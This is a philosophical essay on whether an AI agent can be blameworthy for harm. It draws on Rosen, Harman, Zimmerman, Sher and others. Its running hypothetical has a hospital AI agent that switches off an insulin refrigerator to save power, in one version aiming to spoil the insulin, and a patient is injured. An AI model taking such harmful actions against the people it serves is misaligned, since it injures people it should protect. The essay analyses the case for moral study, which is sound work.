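# Must an AI Understand Harm to Be Responsible for It? Knowledge, Consciousness and Intention in Moral Responsibility

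## Moral agents, moral patients and the meanings of responsibility

People are morally responsible for their conduct when others may properly praise or blame them for it. According to the opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging someone responsible means attributing certain powers and capacities to that person and seeing the behaviour as arising, in the right way, from the use of those powers and capacities. Normal adult human beings may have these powers, but philosophers generally think that very young children and non-human animals lack them. Most accounts require, as one of these powers, that a person be aware, in some sense, of what she is doing. Computer programs now carry out long tasks without anyone directing each step, and some of what they do hurts people. This raises the questions of whether such a program could itself deserve blame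 and whether it would first have to understand the harm.

An invented case helps to fix ideas. A hospital wants to use less electricity and gives the job to an AI agent, a program that receives a goal, chooses its own steps and can operate other equipment. One of its steps is to switch off a refrigerator. The refrigerator holds insulin, the insulin spoils, and a man with diabetes who depends on it is hurt. The case has four versions:

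- (a) The agent had no information about the contents of the refrigerator.
- (b) It had the inventory file, which listed the insulin, but did not consult it.
- (c) It recorded that the insulin would spoil and went ahead, to save the electricity.
- (d) It switched the refrigerator off in order to spoil the insulin.

If a human technician had done what the program did, the technician's responsibility would be easy to judge. A technician who had no way of knowing about the insulin has an excuse. One who never opened the file was careless, one who knew and carried on did something worse, and one who wanted the insulin to spoil set out to do harm. The refrigerator, the switch and the injury are the same in all four cases, so the difference must lie in the technician's mind. It is unclear whether anything in the program could make the same difference. Until we know, "recorded" and "in order to"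 are only descriptions of how the program ran.

### Agents and patients

Software engineers use "agent" for programs that act with some independence. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that several authors speak of "artificial moral agents" in a similarly undemanding sense, in which questions of responsibility and rights do not arise. The sense relevant to blame is more demanding. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, defines a moral agent as a genuine source of moral action, roughly an entity that can act from moral reasons and can be morally responsible for what it does. The hospital's program is an AI agent by stipulation, which leaves open whether it is a moral agent.

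A moral patient is a being that matters morally for its own sake, so others can wrong it. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast this with a wheelchair, which may matter a great deal, but only because of the person it helps. Likewise, spoiling the insulin wrongs someone only because the man needed it.

Moral patients do not need to understand harm to be wronged. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The bear deserves no blame, because moral requirements do not apply to it, but a person who tortured it for fun would wrong it, because it feels pain and has interests. The same is true of infants. If a newborn had needed the insulin, the wrong would have been no less serious, even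 though a newborn understands nothing about refrigerators or harm. The requirement to understand harm applies only to agents. Someone who argues that we owe a program nothing because it feels nothing is making a claim about the program as a patient, and needs a further argument to show that it cannot be to blame.

On the strictest traditional view, which Formosa and colleagues connect with Kant, moral agents and moral patients are the same beings, because only rational agents have direct claims on us. Work on the ethics of animals rejected half of this view by admitting patients, such as the bear, that are not agents. The other half, that every agent is a patient, has lasted longer. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, affirms it in a footnote, adding that the reverse might not be true. She does not argue for it there, but her paper's thesis is that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity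 to feel pleasure and pain. If any sentient being is a moral patient, which Butlin and Lappas report as philosophical orthodoxy, it follows that every agent is a patient.

Semler rejects Véliz's thesis, and therefore this route to the conclusion. She thinks an entity could have the capacities that moral agency requires without having any experiences. If moral patients must be conscious, which she leaves open, such an entity would be a moral agent but not a moral patient. Formosa and colleagues imagine a similar entity, an advanced AI system that weighs ethical considerations across many new situations without being conscious. They grant it at most limited moral agency, and they say they are exploring what follows if agency does not require consciousness, not arguing that it doesn't.

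Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, whose 2004 paper on the morality of artificial agents shaped much of this debate, called the category of moral agents that are not moral patients "utterly unrealistic", arguing that such an agent would have to be something that nothing could affect. That objection seems weak, since anyone can affect a wheelchair by bending its wheels without making it a patient. On the view of Formosa and colleagues, the imagined AI system would not consciously register its interests being promoted or frustrated.

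Agents that are not patients are therefore possible only if agency does not require consciousness and being a patient does. Véliz denies the first claim, and many others doubt the second. *Artificial Persons* (2026) collects several of these doubts, including Ladak's conclusion that AI systems with complex enough preferences and goals may have moral standing whether or not they are conscious. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) likewise treats agency and desires as possible grounds for moral standing. On such views, a program that deserved blame might well have moral claims on us too, even if it felt nothing. We don't need to settle this dispute for the refrigerator case, because the program's blameworthiness depends on its capacities as an agent. The dispute matters more for how we should respond to such an agent. Semler concedes, for example, that praise meant to make an agent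 happy would be inappropriate if the agent had no feelings.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

Calling the program responsible for the spoiled insulin could mean several things. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew up the classic list of senses of the word, and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to artificial systems.

The most general sense of responsibility is causal. Porter and colleagues adopt a test on which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. In the hospital, the set might include the insulin on the shelf, the lack of a backup supply, the fact that nobody checked the temperature, and the switching-off. Together these conditions are enough to spoil the insulin, but they would not be enough without the switching-off. The program is therefore causally responsible in all four versions,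 just as a storm would have been if it had cut the power.

"Responsibility" can also mean a duty, as in "keeping medicines cold is the pharmacist's responsibility." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility and contrasts it with retrospective responsibility, which concerns judging people for what they have done. Porter and colleagues also distinguish duties from mere tasks. The program had the task of cutting electricity use, but on their view it had no moral or legal duty, because they take AI systems to be neither moral agents nor legal persons.

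Legal liability, as *What's my role?* (2024) describes it, includes having to pay compensation, coming under a legal order or facing punishment. It can fall on parties who deserve no blame. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021) mentions strict liability, which does not depend on fault, and vicarious liability, under which one party answers for the conduct of another. Under strict liability, a court could order the hospital to compensate the injured man even in version (a), where the program had no information about the insulin, and even if nobody on the staff could have foreseen the accident. Porter and colleagues call causal responsibility a necessary condition of liability, but *What's my role?*, which uses their framework, allows that someone can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution. The program could not be liable on either account because, according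 to Porter and colleagues, no legal system recognises AI systems as legal persons.

The remaining sense of responsibility is blameworthiness, which means deserving blame for an act or its results. Philosophers use this sense when they dispute whether an artificial system could be morally responsible for a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes it from causation with an example that has the same structure as version (a), in which a person flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If the person had no reason to expect an explosion, we may doubt that they are to blame without doubting that they helped cause it.

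Porter and colleagues leave out one entry on Hart's list, capacity-responsibility, which is the possession of understanding, reasoning and self-control. They omit it because they can assume that the human beings in their framework have it. Nobody can assume this of the hospital's program, and whether any artificial system could have it is the question in dispute.

Porter and colleagues write that AI systems are not moral agents because they are not voluntary actors and cannot choose not to act as they do. They state this briefly, as a working assumption of their framework, and note that other authors reach the same conclusion on the grounds that the systems lack sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from reasons of their own. These objections are separable, since an engineer might build a system that answered one of them but not the others.

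### Control and awareness

Objections about choice and understanding correspond to two old conditions on responsibility. In *Responsibility without consciousness*, Lacey (2015) argues that the core idea of Hart's theory goes back at least to Aristotle. On this view, people are responsible for their actions only if they have the cognitive capacity to understand the considerations that bear on what they do and the volitional capacity to control their behaviour. Philosophers now call these the epistemic condition and the control condition, and usually take the two together to be sufficient for responsibility.

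*The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the standard illustration of the epistemic condition. John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, it seems that we cannot blame him for her injury unless the mistake was his own fault. If instead he knew exactly what the button did but someone shoved him against it, he was aware of the danger but had no control over pressing the button.

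Many philosophers understand control as responsiveness to reasons. In Semler's account, this partly requires that the agent would have acted differently if different reasons had been salient. In version (b), where the program never consulted the inventory, the relevant question is whether it would have left the refrigerator running if it had read the entry for insulin. If it would have switched the refrigerator off anyway, it has a defect that more information will not fix.

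According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, the orthodox view keeps the control and epistemic conditions distinct, but some philosophers treat the epistemic condition as part of control, and others deny that there is a distinctive epistemic condition at all. Version (b) shows why the two can be hard to separate, since an agent cannot respond to a reason it never took in.

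### Experience, information and aims

The epistemic condition, at least as first stated, requires awareness of the act and, on various accounts, of its moral significance, its consequences and the alternatives to it. "Awareness" is ambiguous, since being aware of a harm might mean having an experience of some kind or only having information that one can use.

Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, such as feeling pain when one burns one's hand on a stove. Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning and controlling action, whether or not anyone feels anything. Philosophers separate the two by imagining a zombie, a creature that functions just as a human does but experiences nothing. When Semler's zombie touches a hot stovetop, it may scream and pull its hand away, but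 it feels no pain, even though information about the heat is available for its reasoning and action.

Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness because it covers only experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain, and not experiences like seeing a square. Formosa and colleagues imagine a "philosophical Vulcan" whose experiences never feel good or bad, and who is therefore phenomenally conscious but not sentient.

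Véliz leaves open whether subjective experience and sentience are the same thing. She bases her argument on sentience because she thinks that feelings of pleasure and pain, and emotions, matter most for moral agency. Semler argues against what she calls the consciousness requirement, the claim that only a phenomenally conscious being can be a moral agent. She accepts without argument that a moral agent must have access consciousness, so she and Véliz disagree about whether it must feel anything.

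Intentionality and intention are easy to confuse. Intentionality is a mental state's property of being about something. One of Semler's characters, Kaitlyn, believes that Switzerland is a country. Her belief is about Switzerland, and she can hold it without aiming at anything. An intention is a state of aiming at an outcome or being committed to a plan. Another of Semler's characters, Ambre, intends to raise her arm. Intentions have intentionality, since they must aim at something, but beliefs, fears and memories have it too. In version (c), the program's record appears to be about the insulin, but the program aims to reduce electricity use. In version (d), it aims to spoil the insulin.

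The first three versions range from no information to a recorded forecast of the damage. What must an agent understand about a harm before it can be to blame for it? Suppose the record in version (c) is only information the program can use. Does having that information amount to understanding the harm, or does understanding require experience? If the program did understand the harm, would that be enough for blame, or must an agent also intend the harm, as the program does in version (d)?

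## What an agent must be aware of to be blameworthy

John pressed a button that started a treadmill with Mary on it, and she broke her arm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems that John must have been aware of what he was doing, its moral significance, its consequences, and his alternatives to be directly blameworthy. Philosophers disagree about how to understand these requirements and whether all four are necessary. John could still be indirectly blameworthy if his ignorance was his own fault, for example because he ignored a warning sign above the button.

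### The act, its consequences and the alternatives

Any act has many true descriptions. John's single act can be described as moving a finger, pressing a button, starting a treadmill or knocking Mary over. To be blameworthy, he must be aware of the act under a description that connects it with the harm, and he must be aware that he himself is doing it. If he knows that the button starts the treadmill but hasn't noticed Mary, he seems to have an excuse. The hospital's program is in much the same position in version (a) of the refrigerator case. "Switching off a refrigerator" describes its act correctly but doesn't connect it with insulin or a patient.

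Philosophers disagree about how much detail the agent must foresee about the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Zimmerman and Manuel Vargas think the agent must believe that the act could cause exactly the kind of event that occurred, so John must have thought that Mary would or might break her arm. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini think a more general belief is enough, so John need only have thought that someone would or might get hurt.

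The general view is closer to how we ordinarily judge people. If John expected the fall to sprain Mary's ankle and it broke her arm instead, few of us would accept his surprise as an excuse. But the general view needs some limit. Suppose the hospital's program forecast only that the hospital would lose the price of a box of stock. That loss is a kind of harm, but it would be odd to say the program had foreseen a diabetic man's injury. Defenders of the general view have to say how similar the foreseen harm must be to the actual one.

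Version (c) is less clear than it first looks, for the same reason. The program recorded that the insulin would spoil, which is a chemical change inside a refrigerator. A human technician would infer that someone will suffer, without noticing the inference, because everyone in a hospital knows what insulin is for. A program might never make that inference. Unless it also had information linking the insulin to a patient, it foresaw the spoiling but not the injury, and on either view it lacked the belief that blame for the injury requires.

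Vargas, Fischer and Tognazzini also state the requirement in terms of what the agent could reasonably have foreseen. On that reading, John might meet it without having thought of any injury. The requirement then concerns what he could have become aware of, which is much weaker than requiring that he was aware.

Neil Levy argues that a blameworthy agent need not have had alternatives, but must have believed that there were some and understood their significance. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, drawing on a kind of example made famous by Harry Frankfurt, in which something would have stopped the agent from doing otherwise but plays no part in what the agent actually does. Suppose John believes that a device in his arm will force him to press the button if he hesitates. He gives the device no thought and presses the button because he wants Mary to fall. On Sartorio's view, he can be blameworthy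 even though he believes he had no alternative, because the belief did not affect his deliberation.

The first half of Levy's requirement looks easy for a machine to meet. A program that scores several ways of saving electricity has, in some sense, represented its alternatives. Whether it understands their significance depends on what awareness of an act's moral significance requires, and disagreement is sharpest on this point.

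### Wrongness and the features that make an act wrong

John might be aware of the moral significance of his act by believing that it is wrong, which philosophers call *de dicto* awareness. Or he might believe that it will injure Mary for no good reason, which is what makes it wrong, without thinking about right and wrong at all. Philosophers call this *de re* awareness. If blame requires *de dicto* awareness, an agent must have moral beliefs to be blameworthy. If *de re* awareness is enough, the understanding it needs is largely factual.

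Gideon Rosen holds a strong form of the demanding view. He requires the agent to know the facts, to know that the act is wrong, and to know that all things considered she should not do it. On this view, someone who admits that an act is wrong but thinks that self-interest sometimes outweighs morality still acts in ignorance. Levy took a similar position in 2011, but by 2014, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required awareness only of the facts that give an act its moral character. In *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, Sliwa (2016) defends a demanding condition on praise, arguing that a morally worthy act comes from a concern to do what is right together with the knowledge that the act is right. In later work she requires moral knowledge for blame as well.

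On the other side, Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, starts from a case that both camps accept. Anne spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee, thinking it is sugar. If her mistake is not her fault, she is not to blame for poisoning him. Rosen generalizes that ignorance excuses unless the agent is to blame for it, and he extends this to moral ignorance. His example is an ancient slaveholder who knows how awful it is to be a slave. Nobody around him has ever suggested that keeping slaves is wrong, and he thinks about morality as much as an ordinary person does. Rosen concludes that he is blameless.

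Harman objects that Anne's case doesn't support this extension. Anne doesn't know that she is acting wrongly, but she also doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, which is enough to explain why we excuse her. In Harman's view, Anne is blameless because nothing in her state of mind could ground blame. She does not knowingly poison Bill or knowingly risk poisoning him. The slaveholder, however, knows that he is enslaving someone, and that knowledge does ground blame.

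This is a good objection to one of Rosen's arguments, though it doesn't refute his conclusion. Harman says that she offers her own view as an alternative and has not argued for it independently. Rosen also argues that it is unfair to blame people for an act if they blamelessly believe that there is no compelling moral reason against it. Matthew Talbert replies that it is not unfair to blame someone who has hurt us deliberately and in full knowledge of the facts, even if we could not reasonably have expected him to see that it was wrong. His act may still express the judgment that our interests don't matter.

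A case that OUPblog takes from Susan Wolf challenges both positions. JoJo beats peasants on a whim, as his father did, and thinks he is doing the right thing. His upbringing counts heavily in his favour if we ask whether we could fairly have expected him to know better, but much less if we ask what his conduct shows about his regard for the peasants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the whole dispute to this difference. Rosen's side understands responsibility in terms of what we can reasonably expect of an agent, while Talbert's side understands it in terms of the attitudes an act reveals. More examples like JoJo are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute, since each side will interpret them in its own way.

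### Huckleberry Finn

A scene from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* has been unusually prominent in the debate. Huck is travelling down the river with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, but when he meets two slave hunters he can't do it, and he tells them that the man on his raft is white. On the usual philosophical reading, Huck believes throughout that he is doing wrong by helping to "steal" Jim from his owner.

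Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because he responds to Jim's humanity, which is the right reason for helping him, although he cannot bring that reason to consciousness. If she is right, Huck neither believes that his act is right nor is aware of the main feature that makes it right. Arpaly thinks something similar holds for blame, so her view is less demanding than Harman's or Talbert's, which both require awareness of the features that make an act wrong. Sliwa disagrees about Huck. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her objection, we ordinarily praise people for doing the right thing intentionally, and Huck cannot do that if he doesn't know what the right thing is. Zimmerman goes further and blames Huck, because Huck acts on the belief that his act is wrong.

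All of these verdicts assume that Huck is convinced he is doing wrong. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, doubts it. In the version Twain revised for a reading tour that began in 1895, Huck says that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong." After the lie, Huck reflects that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up. Holton concludes that Huck is morally uncertain and confused, and that he does not have "moral blindsight," Holton's term for acting for a moral reason with no awareness of doing so. Huck trusts Jim and knows that Jim trusts him, which gives him grounds to think there is something good about protecting his friend. Holton doesn't claim that moral blindsight is impossible, but he thinks any instance would need a special explanation.

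Arpaly has answered that her argument does not depend on reading Twain correctly. Holton replies, persuasively, that we admire Huck after reading many pages about his friendship with Jim, and that we can't change the story and assume we would admire him just as much. If Holton is right, the example supports only the modest conclusion that someone can act well while unsure whether he is acting well. It does little to justify praising or blaming an agent with no moral awareness at all, because Huck has plenty of moral awareness, even though it is conflicted.

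### Predicting injury without moral beliefs

Now suppose the hospital's program checks the inventory against the patient list. It calculates a high probability that the man with diabetes will become seriously ill, and it switches the refrigerator off anyway. The program does not represent any act as right or wrong.

On Rosen's view, the program cannot be directly to blame, however good its forecast was. Programming it to label such acts "impermissible" would not necessarily meet the requirement. If the label only means that a predicted injury is above some threshold, it adds nothing to the forecast, and it is hard to see why it should count as a moral belief.

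Harman and Talbert require less, and the program seems to meet their requirement, since it has the information that would make a human technician's act a case of knowingly injuring someone. The first reason for caution is that, for Harman, the agent's other beliefs matter too. In her example, Bob knowingly pushes someone to the ground but believes that this is the only way to save that person's life. Likewise, we would judge a program differently if it cut power to the refrigerator to keep a ventilator running, even though it had made the same forecast of injury.

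The second, deeper reason is that even on the lenient view, an accurate forecast of injury would supply the awareness without settling whether the act expressed any attitude that deserves blame. Harman suggests, following Arpaly, that an act is blameworthy when it results from caring too little about what is morally significant, and Talbert looks for a judgment that other people do not merit consideration. The slaveholder has attitudes of this kind, since he thinks about his slaves and gives their interests too little weight. It is much less clear whether a program has them if it gives injuries no weight because nobody built it to weigh them. The program may be the extreme case of caring too little, or it may neither care nor fail to care, just as a pocket calculator shows no disrespect to the people whose debts it adds up.

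### Belief, knowledge and the third drink

So far "aware" has covered several different states of mind. Some philosophers call the epistemic condition the "knowledge condition", which suggests that an agent must know what she is doing to be blameworthy. Rosen gives a counterexample. Dorfman buys arsenic and puts it in his wife's tea, and she dies as he planned. The chemist who sold it to him is a notorious liar with a record of selling sugar as arsenic to would-be poisoners. Dorfman's belief that he had bought arsenic was true, but his evidence was too poor for it to count as knowledge, and he is no less blameworthy for that.

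Some philosophers conclude from this that true belief is enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* reports that recent writers tend to equate awareness with true belief and ignorance with the lack of it. Others insist that the belief must be reasonable or justified, but then, awkwardly, Dorfman's gullibility would help to excuse him. Zimmerman and Ishtiyaque Haji do not even require the belief to be true. If the chemist had sold Dorfman sugar, Dorfman would not have harmed his wife, but on their view he would still be blameworthy for what he did because he believed he was doing wrong.

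Suppose the program in the refrigerator case relied on an inventory file that was years out of date and was right about the insulin only by luck. If the program can have beliefs at all, the unreliable file excuses it no more than the unreliable chemist excuses Dorfman.

An agent may be blameworthy without fully believing that its act will cause harm. Harman describes Alice, who spoons cyanide into Bob's coffee while thinking it equally likely to be cyanide or sugar. Alice does not believe that it is cyanide, yet she is directly to blame for poisoning him, and Rosen later granted that such ignorance does not excuse. Many programs similarly produce probabilities without a definite prediction that something will happen. A forecast of a 50 per cent chance of injury could play the same part in blame as Alice's uncertainty. A forecast of one in a million presumably could not, since almost any act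 carries a risk that small.

Another question is whether the agent must have the belief in mind when she acts. Philosophers call a belief occurrent if the agent is consciously thinking of it, and dispositional if she holds it without thinking of it at the time. In Haji's example, Tara believes that getting drunk is wrong, but the thought does not cross her mind as she drinks her third gin and tonic. Haji thinks she may still be blameworthy.

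Zimmerman disagrees, arguing that if Tara does not have the belief in mind, she cannot intend to heed it or ignore it. She therefore acts neither on the belief nor in spite of it, and it plays no role in her reasons for drinking. But he holds that she is to blame only if her belief about wrongdoing plays such a role. Levy once made a related argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. He argued that we can reasonably expect people to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can deliberately reason from a consideration she is unaware of.

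Rik Peels and others argue that beliefs can play a role in our reasons even when they aren't conscious. Someone may decide to go to the park thinking only that she needs a break from work. Her stored beliefs that the park is pleasant and that her friends often go there can still be among her reasons. Requiring conscious beliefs would also excuse too many people. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and feeds the child the wrong food seems to be to blame. It would also be strange if people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing. These objections seem strong enough to justify counting stored beliefs, and Levy himself later accepted that they count.

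It does not follow that the program in version (b) had a stored belief about the insulin. Tara had already formed her belief, and the babysitter had once been told about the allergy, but a technician who never opened the inventory file has learned nothing from it. She does have evidence available, and Harman (2017), in *When is Failure to Realize Something Exculpatory?*, holds that failing to realise something for which one has sufficient evidence excuses in some cases and not in others. Stored belief is harder to distinguish from available evidence in a program, which may retrieve a file as easily as anything else it has stored. But the program had never taken in the entry for insulin, and the entry had no influence on what it did. Either fact makes the file seem closer to an unread document than to Tara's belief.

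The table below checks the four versions against the requirements. For the sake of argument, the program's records count as beliefs, and the program is assumed to have compared switching the refrigerator off with leaving it on. Versions (c) and (d) have the same result in every row because they differ in what the program aimed at, not in what it was aware of.

| Requirement | (a) No information | (b) Inventory not consulted | (c) Recorded the spoiling | (d) Aimed at the spoiling |
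|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of the act under a suitable description | No, only as switching off a refrigerator | No, though the file would have supplied one | Yes, as spoiling insulin | Yes, as spoiling insulin |
| Believed that the act was wrong | No | No | Not unless we add a moral belief | Not unless we add a moral belief |
| Aware of what made the act wrong | No | No | Only if it knew that a patient needed the insulin | Only if it knew that a patient needed the insulin |
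| Foresaw the exact kind of harm | No | No | Only if it forecast this kind of injury | Only if it forecast this kind of injury |
| Foresaw some harm to someone | No | No | Only if it forecast more than spoiled stock | Only if it forecast more than spoiled stock |
| Aware of an alternative and its significance | Of the alternative only | Of the alternative only | Of both, if it was aware of what made the act wrong | Of both, if it was aware of what made the act wrong |
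| State of the information about the insulin | Absent | Available but never taken in | In use when it acted | In use when it acted |

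## Blame for harm the agent did not understand

A technician who switches off the refrigerator without opening the inventory file, as in version (b), does not know that she is spoiling insulin. She fails nearly every test of awareness philosophers have proposed, but most people would blame her because she should have looked. Her ignorance seems to be her own fault, and philosophers call such ignorance culpable. Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy agree that culpable ignorance does not excuse a person, but they argue that it is much rarer, or much harder to establish, than we suppose.

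### The regress argument

If John mistook the treadmill button for a light switch, whether he is to blame for the harm depends on whether the mistake was his fault. He doesn't seem directly to blame for the mistake, since people can't choose their beliefs at will. But he could have read the booklet that the fitness centre gave him when it hired him, or asked a colleague to show him around. Holly Smith (1983) called such a failure a "benighting act." The agent passes up a chance to improve her knowledge, or damages the knowledge she has, and later does wrong because of the resulting ignorance.

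Throwing away a booklet is an act like any other, so the usual conditions on blame apply to it. If John knew that he ought to read the booklet, he is to blame for throwing it away. If the thought never occurred to him, then that further piece of ignorance must be his fault too, and we have to look for an even earlier benighting act. The argument, which Zimmerman published in 1997 and Rosen and Levy later developed, runs roughly as follows:

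1. Someone who does wrong without realising that it is wrong has an excuse, unless she is to blame for not realising it.
2. Nobody can choose at will what to believe, so nobody is directly to blame for being ignorant.
3. A person is therefore to blame for her ignorance only if it resulted from a benighting act for which she is to blame.
4. Step 1 applies to the benighting act as well. Unless she realised at the time that it was wrong, she is to blame for it only if she is also to blame for a still earlier benighting act.
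5. This search can't go back for ever. Either it ends in something she did while aware that it was wrong, or she is not to blame at all.
6. So a person is to blame for an act only if she was aware that it was wrong, or if it resulted from something else that she did while aware that *that* was wrong.

Akrasia is acting against one's own judgment about what one ought to do. On this argument, all blame begins with an akratic act. Rosen summarizes the argument as "Our first sin must be a knowing sin" (quoted in Talbert 2013, *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame*).

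The argument covers moral ignorance too, which is why Rosen excuses the ancient slaveholder. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, adds the more recent case of an American father who, in about 1952, saves for his sons' education but not his daughters' because everyone he takes seriously thinks this is how things should be. Rosen says the father treats his daughters unfairly but is not to blame, since seeing a reason to act differently would have taken exceptional moral insight.

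Not every missed chance to learn something is a fault. Rosen's example is Ed, who watches carefully for signs but misses them and wanders on to private land. The municipal office had a record of the boundary, and Ed could have checked it beforehand. But he is morally required only to take the precautions that a person of ordinary prudence would take, and such people don't research a walk in the woods. Switching off a hospital refrigerator calls for more care. A prudent technician would at least ask what was in it, so the technician in version (a) has a good excuse only if she had nobody to ask and nothing to read. In version (b) she had the file, and she seems to have breached a duty by not opening it.

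According to the regress argument, however, someone who breaches a duty to find out is to blame only if she knew she was breaching it. Even then, philosophers disagree about how much she is to blame for. Holly Smith distinguishes three positions on whether culpable ignorance excuses the later act. It is no excuse on the Conservative position, a partial excuse on the Moderate position, and a full excuse on the Liberal position. If two technicians knowingly skip the file, and one then switches off a refrigerator full of insulin while the other switches off an empty one, a Liberal would blame both for skipping the file but neither for spoiling the insulin.

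### Why blame becomes rare

The technician in version (b) is blameworthy only if she at some point thought she ought to open the file, or take some other precaution, and then did not. People who skip a check usually don't think this, because they are in a hurry or the check does not occur to them. Zimmerman and Levy conclude that people rarely perform benighting acts knowingly, and Levy cites empirical research in support.

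Rosen's point is more about what we can know. Even if the technician did think that she ought to open the file, she may have either acted against that judgment or changed her mind at the last moment and decided that the file could wait. If she changed her mind, she again acted in ignorance, and we have to look for an earlier act to blame her for. An observer could not easily tell which of these happened, and she might not know either. Rosen concludes that we can hardly ever be confident that someone is blameworthy. Robison (2017), in *Skepticism about Skepticism about Moral Responsibility*, grants that blame requires akrasia but rejects this conclusion, partly because Rosen's reasoning would, at best, depend on a much more general scepticism that also threatens our judgments about who deserves praise. This objection may be right, but it does not challenge the akrasia requirement or the resulting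 claim that people who never think of checking are blameless.

The examples in this debate concern human beings, so we have to infer what they imply about the hospital's program. Rosen's worry about hidden minds might be less serious for a program that kept an accurate record of its steps. The record might show that the program had listed the inventory file as relevant and skipped it to save time. Skipping the file would then be a benighting act, perhaps a second before the harm. But for Rosen, the program would be blameworthy only if it also believed that skipping the file was wrong. If it has no moral beliefs, as we supposed earlier, it is blameless in both versions (a) and (b), and so is every other program without moral beliefs.

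### Acting on a known risk

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think an argument with these results must have gone wrong somewhere. The most cautious repair still requires awareness, but less of it. Alexander Guerrero defends the principle "Don't Know, Don't Kill," which holds that someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status is to blame for killing it, unless she believes that something of great moral importance compels her to. She need not believe that the killing is wrong. Guerrero thinks other kinds of moral recklessness can make people blameworthy in the same way.

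This idea divides version (a) of the refrigerator case into two situations. A program might have no information about the contents and not take that into account. Or it might register that the contents are unknown and that hospitals keep medicines cold, and switch off the power anyway. A technician who did the second would be reckless, even though she had no belief about insulin. So ignorance is not always an excuse when the agent is aware of it.

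Philip Robichaud weakens the requirement further. We don't think we are obliged to check our brake lights before every drive, but we may well think it would be good to. Robichaud argues that this thought can be enough to make us blameworthy if the lights fail and someone dies. By the same reasoning, the program in version (b) might be blameworthy if it had counted the file as worth reading, even if it had not treated reading it as required. Levy objects that when a person has adequate reasons on both sides, trivial factors will settle what she does, so we can't reasonably expect her to choose one way. I think this objection is too weak, because people often have to choose between options they have adequate reasons to take, and we don't usually regard those choices as beyond their control. A more serious limitation is that neither proposal applies to an agent to whom the risk never occurs.

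### Whether the agent could and should have realised

George Sher's best-known example concerns an agent of this kind. Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school, which never takes long. This time, a dispute about misbehaviour and punishment keeps her there for hours. She forgets the dog, which is unconscious when she returns. Sher thinks she is to blame, even though she bears the dog no ill will and was not at fault earlier. Leaving a dog for a few minutes does not seem wrong, and she could not have predicted the dispute.

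Sher concludes that someone can be directly to blame for what she does in ignorance. Fernando Rudy-Hiller, who calls views of this type "capacitarian," says that an ignorant agent is blameworthy if she could and should have been aware of the relevant fact and had a fair opportunity to become aware of it. This gives the ordinary verdicts on our two technicians. In version (a) she had no opportunity to learn about the insulin, so she is excused. In version (b) she could have read the file, nothing stopped her, and anyone doing her job should have read it, so she is blameworthy.

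Levy objects that we don't notice or remember things by deciding to. If nothing reminds Alessandra of the dog, expecting her to remember it means expecting her to do so "by chance or by some kind of glitch in their agency," as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. Sher answers that blame doesn't depend on control, and that it is enough for the lapse to come from traits that make Alessandra the person she is, such as her concern for her children. Angela Smith replies that a merely causal connection between a person's psychology and a harm isn't the right kind for blame. This seems correct, since the storm that cuts the power also causes harm by being the way it is, and we don't blame the storm. In 2019 Rudy-Hiller revised his own view, adding that the agent must be aware of the risk that her attention or memory will fail and must know how to prevent that failure. This answers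 much of Levy's objection, but it excuses many of the forgetful people whose apparent blameworthiness originally made the view attractive.

It is hard to tell whether a trained program can meet these conditions. Randolph Clarke and Rudy-Hiller judge whether someone could have noticed a fact by whether she has noticed such things on similar occasions in the past. Sher asks whether she would have noticed it across a suitable range of similar situations. For human beings, we largely have to guess the answer to Sher's question. With a program, engineers could run the case again a hundred times with small changes and count how often it opened the file. If it did so 95 times, this would be good evidence that it had the capacity, but the failure that spoiled the insulin would look like an accident, and Levy says we can't hold accidents against anyone. If it opened the file only five times, the failure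 would not look like an accident, but we would doubt that the program had the capacity. The same difficulty arises for Alessandra, although we can overlook it because nobody can repeat her afternoon to check.

"Should" is harder to apply than "could." According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, capacitarians hold that what we ought to be aware of depends on what we are morally obliged to do. Alessandra should have remembered the dog because she owed it care. If the program has no moral obligations, "it should have read the file" may mean only that the program did not work as its makers intended. We can say in the same sense that a smoke alarm should have gone off, without morally blaming the alarm.

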